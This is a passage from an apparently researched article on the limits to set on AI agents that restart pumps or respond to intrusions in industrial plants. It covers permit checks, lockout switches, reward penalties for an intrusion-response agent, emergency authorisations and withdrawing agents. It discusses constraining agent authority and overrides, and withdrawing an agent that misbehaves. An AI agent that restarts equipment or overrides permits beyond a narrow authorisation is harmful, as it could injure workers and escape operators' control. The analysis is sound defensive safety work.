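Suppose technicians spend 80 hours a year at the station, about 1% of the time. Of 16 trips a year, 12 are unrelated to their work and 4 are caused by it. Someone is present at about 4.1 of the 16 trips, or one in four. An agent that relied on the 1% figure would underestimate the chance that someone is present during a trip by a factor of about 28.

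Whether equipment is safe to restart also depends on why it tripped. A starter that dropped out when the power dipped may be ready to run, but a breaker that opened on a short circuit is not. In the US workplaces it covers, 29 CFR 1910.334 forbids manually re-energising a circuit that a protective device has opened until someone has determined that it is safe. The rule does not mention AI, and it is arguable whether an agent's command counts as manual, but re-energising a short circuit is just as dangerous when an agent does it.

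| Option | What the site gains | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send a technician | Someone can look for people and find out why the pumps stopped | At least 90 minutes without pumping |
| Install a remote test | Cameras, gate switches and fault readings give an answer in seconds | A person behind a pump may be out of view |
| Authorise one restart in advance | Pumping resumes quickly after a simple loss of power | It depends on correct records of visitors and permits |
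| Accept downtime | Nobody has to decide in a hurry | Customers may lose supply |

If the tank holds several hours of water, there is time to send a technician, and that is clearly the best choice. If it holds only 20 minutes of water, a narrow authorisation may be justified. It could allow one restart, only after a power dip, and only if no permit is open and no breaker has tripped on a fault. A second trip would end the authorisation.

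A "site occupied" switch would make that restart much safer. The technician turns it on when they arrive, which physically disconnects every remote start circuit, so the protection doesn't depend on the agent's records. Technicians will sometimes forget the switch, so they still need a personal lock for the job itself.

*Establishing Governance Frameworks for Agentic AI in Industrial Operations*, a blog post by Manditereza for the software company HiveMQ, recommends more caution. It suggests that an optimisation agent should only monitor during start-ups and shutdowns, while operators keep direct control. A site that followed this advice would not let such an agent restart the station.

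### Responding to an intrusion

In the Booz Allen tests, an AI model took about 16 minutes to get from the outer perimeter into the control zone, so sending a technician to the site may be too slow. This is the best argument for letting an agent act without a check at the equipment, but the intrusion-response agent illustrates the difficulty, because it can reboot a live process.

Le and Stadler built that agent at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm (*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, 2026). Every 30 seconds, it decides whether to wait, reset one of three supervisory computers, reset one of two water-tank processes, or reset everything. If a person needs 40 minutes to reach the plant, the agent makes 80 decisions before they arrive.

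During training, the agent learned to minimise its total penalty. Each 30-second period with a corrupted tank process adds 10 points, resetting a process adds 3, and resetting a computer adds 2. By that formula, resetting the whole system adds 12. Counting only the next period, resetting a process is worthwhile once the chance that it is corrupted exceeds 30%.

The formula has no penalty for injuring somebody at the tank. Suppose the penalty were 100,000 points and one process reset in 1,000 injured a person. The risk of injury would add an average of 100 points to the penalty for each reset, so even if the process were certainly corrupted, a reset would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than about five minutes of corruption. If a permit lookup cut the chance of injury to one in 100,000, that risk would add only 1 point. The lookup takes far less than 30 seconds, so an agent can make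 resets much safer with little delay.

Le and Stadler acknowledge they have not yet considered operational safety and plan to do so on an industrial testbed. They tested the agent on an emulated network with no physical tanks. Its best version performed almost as well as an agent that could see the whole attack, but Pogorelec points out that this version relied on a model of how the attacker behaves. A real intruder may not behave as the model predicts.

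A reset can also interfere with the command check. In Le and Stadler's system, resetting a component changes its network address, and software passes the new address to the supervisory computers. If the command check does not receive the new address, it may lose contact with the PLC. It may also send a command to the wrong machine if another controller later takes the old address.

Advance authorisation is better used when it limits the agent to actions on the network. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) proposes automated responses based only on controls that a site already trusts, and in its factory example "none of these touches the process". An agent could block a vendor's remote access or cut the link to the office network while the PLCs keep running the pumps. This doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside a PLC, but it gives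 somebody time to get there.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for office networks, instead lets its agent act alone only on reversible steps and requires a plan for undoing each one. That rule works well for blocking an account but poorly for machinery. If the agent starts P-101 by mistake, it can stop the pump but cannot undo an injury to the fitter.

A remote test is also less useful during an intrusion, because the intruder may control the screens and readings the site would rely on. The test needs its own sensors and connection, such as a camera on a separate cellular link.

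If the intruder may have reached the PLC, the site may have to accept downtime. The site could let an agent stop listed equipment once engineers have checked that each stop is safe, but not let it start that equipment again. The PLC should also restart with its outputs off and its pumps in manual mode. Otherwise a reboot meant to protect the plant could start P-101.

### Emergencies that cannot wait

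For foreseeable emergencies, conventional automation is usually better than an agent. A PLC can start a standby cooling pump as soon as flow is lost, using a short program that engineers have tested. *The Industrial AI Agent Manifesto* (van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, 2026), a vendor-led proposal published by the Digital Twin Consortium, likewise leaves emergencies that need a response in under a second to PLCs and safety instrumented systems. An agent's authority to act matters mainly for combinations of faults that nobody programmed for.

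Suppose a reactor has lost its cooling pump and will overheat in 12 minutes. The standby pump needs a start command, but the permit register is offline. At a staffed plant, sending an operator is clearly the best option, because they might reach the pump in five minutes and have time to check whether a fitter is working on it before pressing the start button. At a site 40 minutes away, nobody could arrive before the reactor overheats.

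The choice at the remote site depends on what other protections remain. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody is exposed at the standby pump without a lock. If the site refuses the start, a safety function should stop the reaction (PFD 0.005), and if that fails, a relief valve should vent the reactor (PFD 0.01). If their failures are independent, both fail in about 1 in 20,000 refusals. The two risks are then similar, especially since a burst reactor could hurt more people than a pump. But if the safety function is in bypass, about 1 in 100 refusals leads to a burst, and starting the pump is far safer.

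A remote test can improve these odds within seconds. With the register offline, a camera on the pump could still show a fitter at work, and a position switch on its disconnect could show that the pump is isolated. Neither proves that nobody is there, but the site only needs to know which risk is greater.

The site should work out the answer beforehand, because nobody will calculate it well in 12 minutes. An advance authorisation could name one standby pump and one trigger, such as low cooling flow on two separately wired meters. It could allow a single start within ten minutes, after a siren has sounded at the pump. It should give the agent no power over safety functions. The agent could not override a padlock, and should not be able to, because the fitter protected by the padlock may have no way of knowing about the emergency.

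Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley put human authority above any agent's approval and allow agents no direct path to equipment, but they would go further in one respect by giving their highest level of authorisation to "safety authority agents with ultimate override capability". If that override extended to the permit lookup, an urgent start would be no safer than one with the permit missing from the register.

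Accepting downtime means shutting the reactor down early, while the ordinary controls still work. This is often the right choice when nobody can check the standby pump, and the only choice if that pump has been taken apart. When a permit covers work on a standby pump, the site should therefore ask what happens if the main pump fails during the job. An agent that can read permits would be good at raising that question before the fitter starts.

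### Running the plant without the agent

All these arrangements assume that the site can withdraw the agent if it misbehaves. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The figure appears in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November report from the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, as The IT Nerd (2026) notes in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

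*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that another 34% of the 696 practitioners surveyed described their organisations as partially capable and 40% did not know. In a smaller survey of security leaders, everyone who answered expected their plants to keep running through a full compromise of the office network, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. Yet the leaders reported that only 58% of their exercises required the participation of the plant managers and frontline staff who would operate those controls.

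The 15% figure probably understates how many sites could manage without an agent, because the survey question was about running with no central control system at all. Withdrawing an agent leaves the PLCs, screens and alarms in place. A plant that added an agent last year can most likely go back to running as it did before. Going back becomes riskier as experienced operators leave and new ones learn the job with the agent doing part of it. In the same survey, 68% said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk.

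Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley propose withdrawing an agent in four stages: closer human supervision, fixed rules, manual operation with the agent only advising, and full manual control. Under fixed rules, the PLC would start pump P-101 at one level and stop it at another, as many plants did before they had agents.

After the agent's account is withdrawn, a target level it raised stays in the PLC, and a start request it sent may still be waiting. After each of Joo and Kim's runs, software restored the original setpoint and read it back. A plant could do the same and clear any outstanding start bits. It could also run a full shift without the agent every few months as practice. That shift should include a maintenance job, so that operators practise checking permits before starting a pump themselves.
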